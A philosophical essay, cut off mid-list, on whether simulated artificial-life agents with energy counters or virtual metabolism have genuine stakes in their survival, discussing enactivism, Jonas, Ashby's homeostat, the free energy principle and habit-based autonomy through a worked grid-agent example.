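# Whether simulated death and virtual metabolism give artificial agents anything at stake

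## What it means for an agent's existence to be at stake

Enactivism, a position in philosophy and cognitive science, holds that cognition is the activity by which a self-maintaining system makes sense of its surroundings in terms of its own continued existence. The stock example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which enactivists argue matters to the bacterium because it would fall apart without it. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but it stays intact whether the room is warm or cold. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch brought the name into use with their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. Later enactivists, notably Ezequiel Di Paolo, have tied the position closely to a theory of what makes a thing alive.

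Many computer programs now contain agents whose situation looks much like the bacterium's. Researchers in artificial life (the study of life by building lifelike systems) and reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward) give a simulated agent a supply of energy that falls as the agent moves, and they stop the agent when the supply runs out. They often call this death, though no physical thing perishes when the simulated energy reaches zero. The agents learn or evolve to find food, and an onlooker can easily take one for a hungry animal. Whether such an agent has anything at stake in the enactivist sense depends on exactly what that sense requires.

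### An agent with ten units of energy

Suppose a program moves an agent around a square grid, one cell at a time. The agent starts with 10 units of energy. Each step uses 1 unit, a cell with food adds 5, and the run ends at 0. The program tracks this energy with an energy counter, a number that falls as the agent acts, rises when it feeds and ends the run at zero.

Suppose an agent starts with 10 units of energy, spends 1 per step and gains 5 each time it finds food. Without food it lasts 10 steps, and to continue indefinitely it must find food once every 5 steps on average. If the nearest food is 4 cells away, an agent with 7 units arrives with 3 and leaves with 8. An agent with 3 units can still move but cannot reach the food, so its run will end in three steps whatever it does. Theorists call the limit of the states from which a system can continue to exist its viability boundary. Here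 that boundary lies above zero and shifts with the distance to food. An agent with exactly 4 units reaches the food with none left, and it survives only if the program adds the food's energy before checking for zero.

One version of the agent wanders at random and ignores its counter. Another heads for the nearest food whenever its counter drops below 6. Both stop when the counter reaches zero. The forager will usually last longer, and it is the only one whose counter affects where it goes.

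When a run ends, the forager loses the steps it would have taken and, if the program discards it, whatever it learned during the run. The code and the computer survive, and a new run with 10 fresh units starts in a fraction of a second. A programmer could rename the counter "score" and the ending "game over" without changing any of the agent's moves. Still, the forager does depend on its own behavior in this limited sense, since it acts only as long as it feeds and feeds only because of how it acts. Anyone who finds that insufficient needs to explain what more a living thing has. The enactivist explanation comes largely from Hans Jonas.

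### Jonas on metabolism

The German-born philosopher Jonas published *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966, but its central idea is already present in his wartime letters to his wife, *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*. The letters start from inanimate matter. A particle stays the same particle without doing anything. Its position distinguishes it from other particles, and it is the same one later because an unbroken path through space and time connects the two moments. Jonas called this kind of persistence mere continuance.

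An organism's matter keeps changing. It takes material in, builds itself out of it and expels it, so that after a while little of the original matter remains. Its form persists, but only through this exchange. Jonas concluded, "Should it ever become what merely continues, it would cease to be." An organism's being alive shows only over time, as it renews itself, because at any single instant it is a lump of matter with a certain composition.

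That gives a sense in which an organism can cease to exist and a machine cannot. An engine also takes in material and expels it, but the fuel passes through an engine that is already there. Petrol does not turn into pistons. Switch the engine off and it stands in the garage, every part in place, until someone switches it on again. It has merely stopped. When an organism's metabolism fails for good, no finished thing is left behind waiting for a restart, because the organism was never anything over and above the process that has failed. (Dried tardigrades and bacterial spores make trouble for a tidy version of this. They suspend nearly all their metabolism, sometimes for years, and then resume. A follower of Jonas can answer that they live through the gap on structures that metabolism built, though the answer concedes that a living thing may pause.)

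On this account, the grid agent's food is like petrol. Eating changes a number but does not make or repair the rules that move the agent. Those rules would be unchanged after a thousand steps without food.

Jonas also makes a larger claim, that metabolism brings concern into the world. *"The Phenomenon of Life", by Hans Jonas*, Di Paolo's review of the book's 2001 edition, explains the reasoning. An organism does not depend on any particular batch of matter, since it can exchange one for another, but it always needs some. This need divides the events around it into those that bear on its survival and those that do not, and value arises with that division. The need is the organism's own, not one assigned to it. Jonas argued that we can know a bacterium has an interest in the outcome, and is not just a chemical process that can be described that way, because human beings are organisms too and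 know need from the inside. A disembodied mind would see dynamic form but could still doubt that the bacterium had any such interest.

The appeal to inside knowledge is the least secure part of the argument. Critics object that it projects human experience onto microbes, and it is hard to see how anyone could check it against a single cell. The structural part of the argument, about what persists and how, does not depend on this appeal, so one can accept that a bacterium exists only through its own activity and stay agnostic on whether it has an inner life.

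Jonas was firm that a goal-seeking machine has purposes its makers gave it, and that achieving or missing them does not make the machine what it is. Di Paolo was less sure that this settled the question. Jonas had argued that metabolism generates value through its own logic, but he wrote about animals, with their movement, perception and emotion, as if each new form of life brought its own values, and he never explained how. If new forms of life can have values that do not derive from metabolism, a machine that does not metabolise might conceivably have values too.

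### Self-production and what enactivists built on it

While Jonas was working in philosophy, two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Varela, arrived at a similar picture of the organism through cell biology. Weber and Varela (2002) combined the two accounts in *Life after Kant*, which distinguishes two meanings of "purpose". One is apparent design, such as the fit of a wing to flight, which was Darwin's concern. The other is a purpose internal to the individual, its striving to go on, which Weber and Varela took to be a real feature of organisms and not something an observer adds. They were arguing against the view that purpose in biology is only a manner of speaking, because natural selection produces creatures that look goal-directed and a more careful description would leave out the goals. A grid agent plainly shows apparent design, since someone designed it, but the question is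 whether it also has an internal purpose.

Maturana and Varela used the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for the way an organism's network of processes makes the components and boundary that constitute it. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting molecules concentrated enough for the reactions to continue.

Many things maintain themselves without producing themselves. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, give the example of a tornado, which holds its shape for a while by rearranging air that was already there, whereas a cell synthesises parts that did not exist before. They offer this difference as a rule of thumb and admit that the cases are not always clear-cut.

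Autopoiesis is a concept about cells, or at least about things with parts and a boundary. Enactivists also use a more abstract concept, operational closure. A system is operationally closed when each of its processes depends on, and helps to enable, other processes in the system. Such a system can still be open to its surroundings, as a cell is to sugar and heat.

The grid agent's activity forms a loop of a sort, since moving leads to food, food keeps the counter above zero, and a counter above zero lets the agent move. But each step also depends on the line of code that subtracts 1, the line that checks for zero, and the computer that runs both, and the agent does nothing to maintain any of these. Whether the agent has closure depends on whether the code and computer count as conditions of its existence or as the physics of its world, comparable to the laws of chemistry, which a cell does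 not maintain either.

A system is precarious when its processes would run down or stop without the activity of the system they form. A stone arch is not precarious in this sense, because its stones hold each other up without any ongoing activity. A cell is, because its enzymes and membrane constantly degrade and only the cell's own work replaces them. In the grid, the running down is a subtraction rule that somebody wrote. If that rule were deleted, the agent would wander forever, as intact as before, but decay can't be removed from a cell without changing the cell in other ways. Enactivists call a system autonomous when it is operationally closed and precarious. This notion grew out of autopoiesis, but Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe later developments as extensions of the original theory and "perhaps even departures" from it, and warn that the label "autopoietic enactivism" can therefore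 mislead.

Stapleton and Froese point out that with an ordinary laboratory robot, the observer decides where the system's boundary lies. The observer can treat the system as the single robot, the swarm it belongs to, or the robot together with its environment, depending on which suits the explanation. A cell, by contrast, creates its own boundary by making a membrane. In the grid program, nothing settles whether the counter belongs to the agent or to its surroundings, and programmers put it on either side.

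### Why self-production was not enough

Autopoiesis, or self-production, is all-or-nothing. A bacterium in rich broth is autopoietic, and so is one that has almost run out of sugar, until it falls apart. The bare concept therefore does not distinguish doing well from doing badly. That is awkward for a theory meant to explain why things matter, because most of what matters to an animal, such as hunger and fatigue, comes in degrees. Robustness does not help, because a robust system can absorb a great deal of disturbance without registering anything until it is too late.

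To fill this gap, Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005) added adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is drifting towards its own breakdown and to act against the drift. According to Stapleton and Froese, the system must be able to tell how the changes it is undergoing shape its path among the states in which it can survive, and to regulate that path. Two bacteria may contain the same amount of sugar while one is heading towards starvation and the other is recovering. An adaptive system responds to that difference in direction before either condition becomes fatal.

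The addition lets values come in degrees. Stapleton and Froese report the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti's remark that it makes room for preferences, whereas autopoiesis alone allowed only for life or death. It also means that some very simple self-producing systems fall short of being agents. Such a system can persist only as long as conditions happen to suit it.

The grid agent can imitate much of this. The rule "head for food below 6" reacts only to the counter's current value. It treats two agents with 5 units each identically, even if one is next to food and the other is 4 cells away and will arrive with a single unit left. A better controller would subtract the distance to food from the counter and respond when that margin shrinks. It would then detect a drift towards the boundary and act against it, as an adaptive system does. For a stricter enactivist, the breakdown itself is still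 missing, because the definition refers to a system's *own* breakdown and this boundary exists because the program ends runs at zero.

Enactivists build on adaptivity to define sense-making as an agent's evaluation of events by what they mean for its own continuation. Sugar is food for a bacterium because of what the bacterium has to do to go on existing, not because of anything in sugar's chemistry, and the bacterium treats it as food when it swims toward higher concentrations. This evaluation need not involve thought or an inner picture of a goal. Stapleton and Froese contrast such an agent with the usual robot, which a designer has programmed, or an evolutionary procedure has shaped, to move *as if* it were satisfying needs. They follow Weber and Varela in holding that a living system does not have to act as if it had needs, since a system with no needs left is not alive.

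Enactivists disagree about what an agent requires. Some hold that autopoiesis is necessary for life and life is necessary for cognition. Others think autonomy is enough, which they define without reference to cells or membranes. Stapleton and Froese deny that their own account favours carbon, since an artificial system that really produced and maintained itself would count as living whatever it was made of. But they also hold that abstracting an agent's organisation from the physical basis it produces and depends on eliminates the agent's values, because they were values for that particular precarious body. These commitments are in tension. Criteria that concern only organisation seem to apply to a simulation with the right organisation, so excluding the simulation requires the further claim about material precariousness. Stapleton and Froese acknowledge the tension and reply that organisation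 can be relatively independent of its material without every material being suitable.

### Ashby's essential variables

Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines, produced a different way of thinking about survival, one that has influenced the people who build agents at least as much. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how a nervous system that works by fixed physical law could come to behave in ways that keep the animal alive without being told which ways those are.

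Ashby started from the essential variable, a quantity such as blood sugar that must stay within limits if the system is to survive. He described two feedback loops. In the first, which runs continually, the animal's actions change its environment, and these changes affect what the animal does next. The second operates only when an essential variable goes outside its limits. It randomly changes the settings that determine how the animal reacts. If the new behaviour brings the variable back within limits, the animal keeps it. Otherwise, the settings keep changing at random until a behaviour works. Ashby called this kind of system ultrastable.

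Ashby finished building the Homeostat in 1948. It had four connected units, each with a needle moved by currents from the other units. When a needle strayed too far from the centre, a switch moved that unit to another of its 25 settings, whose values Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four units had 390,625 possible combinations of settings. Although no part of the machine contained a description of the solution, it stepped through these combinations until the needles settled. After Ashby interfered with its wiring, it would usually search again and settle again.

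The grid agent could work the same way. A short table would determine which way it turns in each situation, and the program would refill the table at random whenever the counter fell below 3. Most tables would be useless, and many runs would end. Occasionally, a table would happen to lead the agent to food often enough to keep the counter at 3 or above. The program would then leave that table unchanged, and an observer who started watching at that point would see the agent foraging competently.

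Ultrastability shows how a threat to survival can change behaviour without foresight, but it does not show that anything is under threat. Ashby chose the limits of the Homeostat's needles, and a needle beyond its limit did the machine no harm. The machine's variables were essential only because he labelled them so, whereas an animal's blood sugar is essential because its tissues fail without it. Ashby's mechanism also differs from Di Paolo's adaptivity in timing. Ashby's second loop acts only after a variable has left its limits, so if those were the actual limits of survival, the correction would come after death. In practice, evolution or a programmer has to set the trigger for correction inside the limits of survival, as with the threshold of 3 in the grid.

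### Three senses of "at stake"

Much of the argument about simulated agents becomes clearer once one asks which of several things a writer means by stakes.

An agent has functional stakes when a variable affects both what the agent does and whether it continues to act. The forager has functional stakes, but the random wanderer doesn't because its counter never alters its behaviour, even though its runs also end when the counter reaches zero. Functional stakes are easy to build, and easy to verify by changing the counter and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

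A system has constitutive stakes when it exists only through its own activity and can cease to exist if that activity fails. Jonas claimed this of metabolism, and the definitions of closure and precariousness are attempts to state his claim without his existential vocabulary. A bacterium has constitutive stakes if anything does. The forager's behaviour keeps its run going, but it is doubtful that the behaviour keeps the forager in existence, and the answer depends on what one takes the forager to be. If it is the stored program, it outlives every run, but if it is the particular episode of activity on the grid, it ends when the counter runs out.

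Stakes are felt when the system experiences the outcome as mattering to it. Enactivists disagree about how felt stakes relate to constitutive ones. Jonas linked them closely, writing in the 1944 letters that a single-celled organism touching a foreign body senses it and, in the same stimulus, feels itself. Stapleton and Froese more cautiously call a cell affective, meaning that its internal condition influences what its surroundings offer it, but allow that it may not consciously feel anything. They associate feeling with larger bodies, in which a nervous system has to monitor distant organs and get the whole animal to act on their state. On their view, a system could have its existence at stake without experiencing anything. Nobody has a test that would settle whether a bacterium has experiences, let alone a grid agent, and most of the modelling work does not address the question.

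The main dispute is whether functional stakes can ever amount to constitutive ones and, if they cannot, what would have to be added. Five views have emerged.

- Only a system that produces itself has anything at stake, so an energy counter gives an agent nothing to lose however well the agent manages it, a position that Froese and Tom Ziemke turned into design principles for artificial agents.
- A habit can be at stake without a living body, because a pattern of behaviour may keep itself going through its own exercise and die out when the exercise stops.
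- Regulating an internal variable is enough, because an agent that acts to hold a quantity near the level it needs already has better and worse conditions of its own.
- A pattern in a computational world can be precarious in its own right, if it holds together only through what it does under the rules of that world, and the case for this rests on separating three kinds of fragility.
- The agent must be able to lose something outside the simulation, so that its failure costs it more than a number that the next run will restore.

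## The view that only self-producing systems have anything at stake

Strict enactivists begin their case against artificial agents with a machine simpler than the grid agent. It is a small cart that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described in his book *Vehicles* (1984). The cart has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each wheel with its own motor. If each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, the cart steers towards a lamp, because the sensor nearer the lamp speeds up the wheel farther from it. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the cart steers away. Onlookers readily say that a cart wired the first way likes light and one wired the second way fears it.

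In *Organismically-inspired robotics* (2003), Di Paolo asked whether light means anything to such a cart. Swapping its two sensors turns the light-seeker into a light-avoider, and removing a motor makes it drive in circles. An animal that suffered either change would have a hard time finding food, but the cart only moves differently. It is as intact as before, and it would stay intact if left in the dark. Di Paolo concluded that light has no significance for the cart, and that a robot cares about what it is doing only in a figurative sense.

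The cart's movements change what its sensors receive, and its sensors change its movements. Many roboticists hoped that such a closed sensorimotor loop would be enough to make a machine's states meaningful to the machine. Di Paolo thought the loop was necessary but not sufficient. But the cart is an easy case for his argument, because nothing it does affects how long it keeps running. The grid agent's moves do affect how long it runs, and a forager rewired to flee from food lasts only 10 steps.

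### Values from the designer

Roboticists have long tried to give robots something to care about by adding "value systems" or "emotion modules", components that score events as good or bad and adjust the robot's behaviour to match. Di Paolo objected that the designer decides which events get which score. A designer who links "battery low" to "bad" could as easily link it to "good", and the module would run just as well. He argued that nobody can reverse this link at will in an animal, because no trainer can get an animal to treat a threat to its own existence as a reward.

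In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) discuss a robot with two extra inputs, labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs help produce the robot's behaviour, but Froese and Ziemke say that describing it as wanting a drink is metaphorical at best and misleading at worst. They argue that a value module only complicates the function that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, had argued that if facts are meaningless to a program, adding more facts about which ones are relevant will not make them matter. Froese and Ziemke think a number labelled "hunger" has the same problem.

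The claim about animals is false as it stands. In Ivan Pavlov's laboratory, dogs that got food after an electric shock began to salivate at the shock and stopped struggling against it. Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise (1985) gave rats unlimited access to intravenous cocaine, and 90 per cent of them died within 30 days. A defender of Di Paolo can say that the dogs only learned that a shock predicts food, and that the shocks did not threaten their lives. The rats are harder to explain this way, because they kept working for the cocaine while it was killing them.

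A narrower claim survives, which is that a rat has needs that don't depend on what it pursues, and the robot does not. The rats died because cocaine changed what they pursued but not what they needed. No trainer can reverse those needs, because they depend on how a rat's body maintains itself. The robot's "hunger" input doesn't reflect any such need, so if a trainer switched the input's score from bad to good, the robot would not be mistaken about anything.

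The grid agent falls between the rat and the robot. If its programmer makes it head away from food whenever its energy counter drops below 6, its runs will end sooner, much as the rats' lives did, because a run still ends when the counter reaches zero. The argument against treating a bare reward signal as a stake therefore doesn't work against an energy counter. But the programmer can also change the rules so that food subtracts 5 and each step adds 1, and then an agent that avoids food will last longer. Nobody can reverse the effect of food on a rat in this way. The strict enactivist still has to explain why it matters that somebody wrote the rules, and that requires a positive account of what living things have that the agent lacks.

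### Froese and Ziemke's two requirements

Froese and Ziemke's first requirement is constitutive autonomy, their name for operational closure combined with precariousness. They describe a system that meets it as "being by doing". A robot with a flat battery is still the same robot, so they call its existence "being by being".

Like autopoiesis, constitutive autonomy is all-or-nothing, so Froese and Ziemke add Di Paolo's adaptivity as a second requirement. They hold that sense-making needs both, but don't claim that the two together are enough for agency.

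Froese and Ziemke consider whether a robot could have adaptivity alone. They discuss Paul Bourgine and John Stewart's proposal that a system is cognitive if it uses its sensations to guide actions that keep it within some limit. Bourgine and Stewart's hypothetical example was a robot that moves about on a table and must neither stop nor fall off the edge. Froese and Ziemke add a rule that the robot must also stay on one half of the table. By Bourgine and Stewart's definition, the robot then stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot. Froese and Ziemke argue that such a limit matters only to the experimenter who imposed it.

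The edge of the table is a harder case for them, since a fall could smash the robot whatever the experimenter thinks. They could answer that the robot never depended on its own activity to stay in one piece, but that answer relies on the first requirement and no longer on the limit being arbitrary.

Froese and Ziemke turn the two requirements into design principles for artificial agents:

- The system must be able to generate its own identity as a system, at some level of description.
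- The system must actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability.

A robot can meet the weak version of the second principle even if a designer or an evolutionary procedure has set the limit. In the strong version, the limit must arise from the system's own self-production. Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the hard problem of enactive AI, because it seems to rule out the two usual ways of making an agent. A designer who specifies the agent's parts has already settled its identity. Artificial evolution scores and selects ready-made individuals, so a designer has to specify those as well. The engineer would instead have to create surroundings in which an agent puts itself together and then behaves in the desired way. In 2009 Froese and Ziemke knew of no artificial system that fully satisfied both principles.

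### The grid agent under the two requirements

The forager fails the first principle because the programmer and the computer supply all its parts, and feeding repairs none of them. It can also stop without ceasing to be what it is. A programmer can pause a run after 7 steps without food and resume it weeks later with 3 units still on the counter.

Froese and Ziemke included the phrase "at some level of description" because a system that looks non-autonomous under one description may be autonomous under another. They apply this idea to EcoBot-II, a robot powered by microbes that digest organic matter in on-board fuel cells. They deny that the robot has a metabolism of its own and agree with its builders that it is a symbiosis of robot and microbes. But if such a robot gathered all its own fuel, its foraging would keep the microbes alive, and they would power the foraging. They suggest that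 this loop might be autonomous even though the robot is not.

A defender of the grid agent can point out that it, like a microbe, has a loop of moving and feeding. Froese and Ziemke cannot easily dismiss the parallel, because they admit that nobody yet knows how to identify an autonomous system in an abstract domain, or even what counts as a process there without thermodynamics. One clear difference they can point to is that a starved microbe, unlike the agent, dies whether or not anyone has written a rule about it.

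The grid agent does better on adaptivity. The version that compares its counter with the distance to food, and acts when the margin shrinks, meets the weak form of the second principle. The table robot shows why this version does not meet the strong form. If the programmer added a line that ended the run whenever the agent entered the left half of the grid, a suitable controller could avoid the left half as competently as it avoids an empty counter. The two limits would then have the same standing, since each is one line of code. An experimenter can also impose a limit on a bacterium by adding penicillin to its dish, but what counts as a threat to an organism depends on how it maintains itself. Penicillin kills a growing bacterium because the bacterium has to keep building its cell wall, and it does not harm species without a cell wall.

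To make the grid agent more like the bacterium, the programmer could delete the line that ends runs at zero and build the agent's body out of pieces that decay. Food would supply the material for new pieces, and the agent would end when too few pieces were left to hold together. In one such simulation, by Bourgine and Stewart, raw material diffuses through a spherical membrane, and the membrane's inner surface helps turn it into building blocks. Bits of the membrane decay and drift away, leaving holes. A building block that bumps into a hole plugs it, unless the hole is so large that the block escapes first. Ikegami and Suzuki made a two-dimensional simulated cell that also moves. Its membrane breaks and heals more often on the side facing away from the richer supply of raw material, so the cell creeps towards the supply, although the program contains no instruction to go there.

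Froese and Ziemke accept both cells as models that satisfy the first principle. They leave open whether a model of a self-producing system can also *be* one, and note that enactivists disagree about this. They are interested in simulations as proofs of concept and as thought experiments whose consequences are hard to foresee, and they allow that natural agency may have material and energetic requirements as well as organisational ones. Yet they classify both simulated cells under "being by doing" and describe the moving one as a minimal model of how a system's goals can be genuinely its own. If they mean "model" strictly, nothing is at stake for the simulated cell. The reason must then be that it lacks something physical metabolism adds beyond organisation, as the philosopher Margaret Boden had argued ten years earlier.

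### Evolution as a designer

If a robot has nothing at stake because a designer chose its values, then animals would seem to have nothing at stake either, because natural selection shaped theirs. Cats, for example, didn't choose to be interested in mice. Selection also worked through something like a value module. It gave animals a liking for sweetness, which is a good guide to calories in fruit but not in diet drinks.

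Froese and Ziemke's account contains a reply. They follow Thompson in holding that selection works on individuals that already maintain themselves, so it cannot be the source of the need for self-maintenance. They also hold that the definition of autopoiesis identifies a living thing by its present organisation, regardless of its history. A bacterium that chemists assembled molecule by molecule would starve without food, just as an identical natural one would.

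The reply is good, but if history is irrelevant to whether a bacterium has needs, it is irrelevant for machines too, and the strict enactivist can no longer object that "the designer chose it". The only remaining ground for disqualifying the grid agent is that it does not now produce itself. The reply also leaves some values unexplained. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and soon dies. Selection gave it the urge to spawn, which does nothing for its own continuation. It is hard to believe that the urge is not the salmon's own. If it is, a creature can have values of its own that do not derive from keeping itself going, which weakens the case for requiring machines to produce themselves.

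### What being alive can tell us

Self-production might be nothing more than intricate chemistry, so Jonas appealed to people's own experience of being alive to argue that it brings concern with it. Froese and Ziemke find a similar line of thought in the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. People find their own world meaningful and perceive other animals as agents, so on this view it is reasonable to suppose that an animal's perceiving and acting make up a meaningful world for it.

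This generalises from a single kind of case. A human being is alive, but also has a brain, a childhood and a language, and we cannot tell by introspection which of these makes things matter. We learn very little about metabolism in particular this way, because nobody feels their cells replacing worn-out enzymes. People feel hunger, a signal from the nervous system that can be missing in someone who is starving and present in someone who has just eaten. In that respect, it resembles the robot's "hunger" input more closely than Jonas's view suggests.

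Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that their claim does not follow by logical necessity, and that it does not explain why there is anything it is like to be an organism. They ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is. This is a fair test, but passing it gives the claim only modest support, because a theory on which every self-regulating system has concerns might be coherent too. The objection mainly weakens claims about felt stakes, since the case for constitutive stakes does not rest on Jonas's appeal.

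### Whether meaning does anything

Ten years later, Froese and Taguchi (2019) raised a doubt from within enactivism in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*. They still agree that living beings find things meaningful because their own existence is precarious, but they question whether that meaning affects behaviour. If physical law fixes every movement of a bacterium, chemistry already explains why it turns towards sugar. The fact that sugar is good for it then seems to play no part, since the bacterium would have turned the same way if nothing had mattered to it.

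Froese and Taguchi respond by revising the concept of nature, proposing that physical causes do not fully determine what happens at the scale of living things. This leaves room for meaning to influence behaviour but does not show that it does. A referee, whose review the journal published with *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, called the step necessary but insufficient and took Froese and Taguchi to agree. Indeterminacy would also do little to distinguish organisms from programs. A programmer could use physical noise to drive the grid agent's choices, and nobody would conclude that food had begun to matter to the agent.

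On a less demanding view, saying that sugar matters to a bacterium may simply describe how its chemistry is organised at a larger scale than single reactions. Meaning and chemistry would then not be competing causes, just as many philosophers deny that a person's reasons compete with the firing of their neurons. But a defender of the grid agent can say the same, since "it turned back because its energy was low" also describes a real pattern in what the program does. Enactivists who take this view have to base their case on self-production alone, because the explanatory role of meaning no longer distinguishes the organism from the program.

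### Whether the free energy principle helps

Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, asked whether the free energy principle could make the enactivist requirements mathematically precise. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the principle from the observation that an organism occupies only a small part of the range of states it could be in. Fish are nearly always in water, and human body temperature is nearly always close to 37°C. The surprise of a sensory state *s* is defined as −log *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability of *s* for that kind of organism, so less probable states are more surprising. An organism cannot calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every state of the outside world that might have produced *s*. But it can in principle compute free energy from its sensory and internal states, and free energy is never smaller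 than surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low too. Active inference means choosing actions that keep free energy low.

Active inference fits too many things to serve as an account of staying alive. When two pendulums hanging from the same beam synchronize, the same mathematics describes each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference. In the "adaptive" kind, which they attribute to living systems, a system compares possible sequences of actions and selects the one with the lowest expected free energy over time. The comparison balances reaching preferred outcomes against learning about the surroundings.

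Kiverstein and colleagues use a simulated bacterium by Tschantz and colleagues as a model of sensorimotor autonomy, meaning patterns of perceiving and acting that sustain themselves. The bacterium can run straight ahead or tumble to change direction, and it chooses by weighing the benefit it expects from running against what it might learn by tumbling. It managed at least some chemotaxis, which is movement guided by a chemical gradient. Kiverstein and colleagues say explicitly that it does not model biological autonomy. It prefers rising sugar concentrations because its model contains that preference, and it has no metabolism that could use the sugar. A programmer could treat the forager in the same way by defining a low counter as an improbable observation, but this would only restate Di Paolo's value module in new notation.

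Other enactivists doubt that this mathematics suits living things at all. Di Paolo and colleagues object that it describes systems that keep returning to the same set of states and keep no trace of how they got there, whereas organisms learn skills, develop and sometimes undergo metamorphosis. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an adaptive agent must sometimes let its free energy rise in order to explore. They think this requires dynamics that move between patterns without settling into any, and that such dynamics would preserve traces of the agent's history. They acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built formal models that show this.

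Aguilera and colleagues raised a more technical objection. They found that, in a class of simple linear systems, the principle's equations hold only if the agent and its environment influence each other symmetrically. But an agent in the enactivist sense also regulates this interaction. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the equations are idealisations, which can describe a system correctly over long periods even if it temporarily violates them. On their own account, however, adaptation happens during these transitional periods, so the idealisation is least accurate for the process that enactivists most need it to describe.

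Kiverstein and colleagues conclude that enactivism needs the principle's formal tools and that the principle needs enactivism's account of why anything matters. So the mathematics alone does not supply what the grid agent lacks. They grant that engineers have struggled to build machines that physically produce themselves, and turn to Di Paolo's proposal that a robot might instead acquire habits that last only if they are exercised. Such a habit need not benefit its owner. Their example is smoking, which can sustain itself for decades while it harms the smoker.

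## The view that a habit can be at stake without a living body

A smoking habit lasts because each cigarette strengthens the craving that leads to the next. If the smoker quits for long enough, the habit may die while the smoker lives on. Di Paolo thought that habits that sustain themselves in this way could give robots something at stake, even though robots aren't alive. In *Organismically-inspired robotics*, the same 2003 paper in which he denied that light means anything to Braitenberg's cart, he proposed that a robot could conserve a way of life instead of life itself.

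A habit in this sense is a loop between an agent's behaviour and the connections in its brain or controller that produce it. The behaviour exercises the connections, and the exercise keeps them in the state that produces the behaviour. Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues (2019), in *Towards modelling social habits*, take their definition from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran, who holds that a habit forms when the stability of a behaviour becomes coupled to the stability of the mechanism behind it. Forming a habit this way requires plasticity, the capacity of connections to change with experience. Braitenberg's cart has none, so its wiring stays the same however many times it approaches a lamp.

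Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, word the enactivist definition of autonomy so that metabolism is only one way to meet it. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could be autonomous identities besides the organism's own. If they can be, stakes do require self-maintenance, as strict enactivists hold, but it need not consist in making a body.

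### A habit on the grid

The grid agent can acquire a simple habit. Suppose each move from one cell to the next leaves a mark of strength 1, and repeating the move adds another 1. Every mark loses a tenth of its strength per step. The agent follows any mark of at least 0.5 and otherwise moves at random.

If the agent happens to walk a loop of 8 cells once, each mark has faded to 0.43 by the time the agent returns to it, which is too weak to guide the agent. If it happens to walk the same loop twice, the marks are still at 0.62 when it returns, so it follows them on a third lap, which strengthens them further and makes the loop self-sustaining.

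This habit can persist while the agent slowly starves. If the loop passes one food cell, the agent uses 8 units of energy per lap and gains 5, yet its own walking maintains the path. The habit can also fail while the agent has plenty of energy. If the agent is held in place for 4 steps, the mark that would have sent it onward drops just below 0.5. The agent then starts to wander, and unless it soon returns to the pattern by chance, the remaining marks fade too.

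The programmer wrote the fading rule and the threshold but nothing that refers to loops or limits their length. A loop of more than 10 steps still cannot sustain itself, because its marks fade too far between visits. That limit follows from how the habit maintains itself, which is roughly what Froese and Ziemke's strong design principle requires and what an energy counter lacks.

### Inverting goggles and a robot that seeks light

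Di Paolo's experiment imitates studies of people wearing lenses that invert or reverse their view. In the 1890s, the American psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that turned his view upside down and left to right, and over several days he regained much of his ability to get about. Ivo Kohler in Innsbruck and the psychologist James Taylor later ran longer studies. Someone who puts on left-right reversing spectacles at first reaches to the wrong side for a cup, but reaches correctly again after days or weeks of practice. One of Taylor's subjects, the mathematician Seymour Papert, wore them for only part of each day and eventually could put them on or take them off while riding a bicycle. People clearly recover their skills, though researchers still disagree about whether the world ever comes to look normal through the spectacles.

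The goggles disrupt volunteers' familiar ways of moving and reaching but do not threaten their metabolism, since someone who misses the cup will still get a drink. Taylor explained the recovery with Ashby's concept of ultrastability, in which a system that loses internal stability keeps changing until stability returns.

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, a conference paper from 2000, Di Paolo gave a simulated robot the same problem. The robot has a round body with two motor-driven wheels and two light sensors. Its task is phototaxis, which means approaching a light and staying near it. Eight artificial neurons control it, each connected to all the others. They form a continuous-time recurrent neural network, in which every neuron's state changes smoothly according to the equation

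τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢzⱼ + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the state of neuron *i*, comparable to the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. The term −yᵢ makes the state drift back to zero without input. The sum adds the firing rates zⱼ of all the neurons, each multiplied by wⱼᵢ, the strength, or weight, of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. Iᵢ is input from a sensor, and τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The firing rate is zⱼ = 1/(1 + exp(−(yⱼ + bⱼ))), which lies between 0 and 1, and the constant bⱼ determines how readily neuron *j* fires.

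The weights can change during the robot's lifetime, but a connection changes only while the neuron that receives it is outside a set range of activity, firing either too little or too much. An evolutionary procedure assigns each connection one of four rules. Santos, Husbands and Froese, in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions* (2010), set them out when they rebuilt the model with fewer neurons:

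- Δw = δηp zⱼzᵢ, so the change depends on how strongly the sending and receiving neurons fire together.
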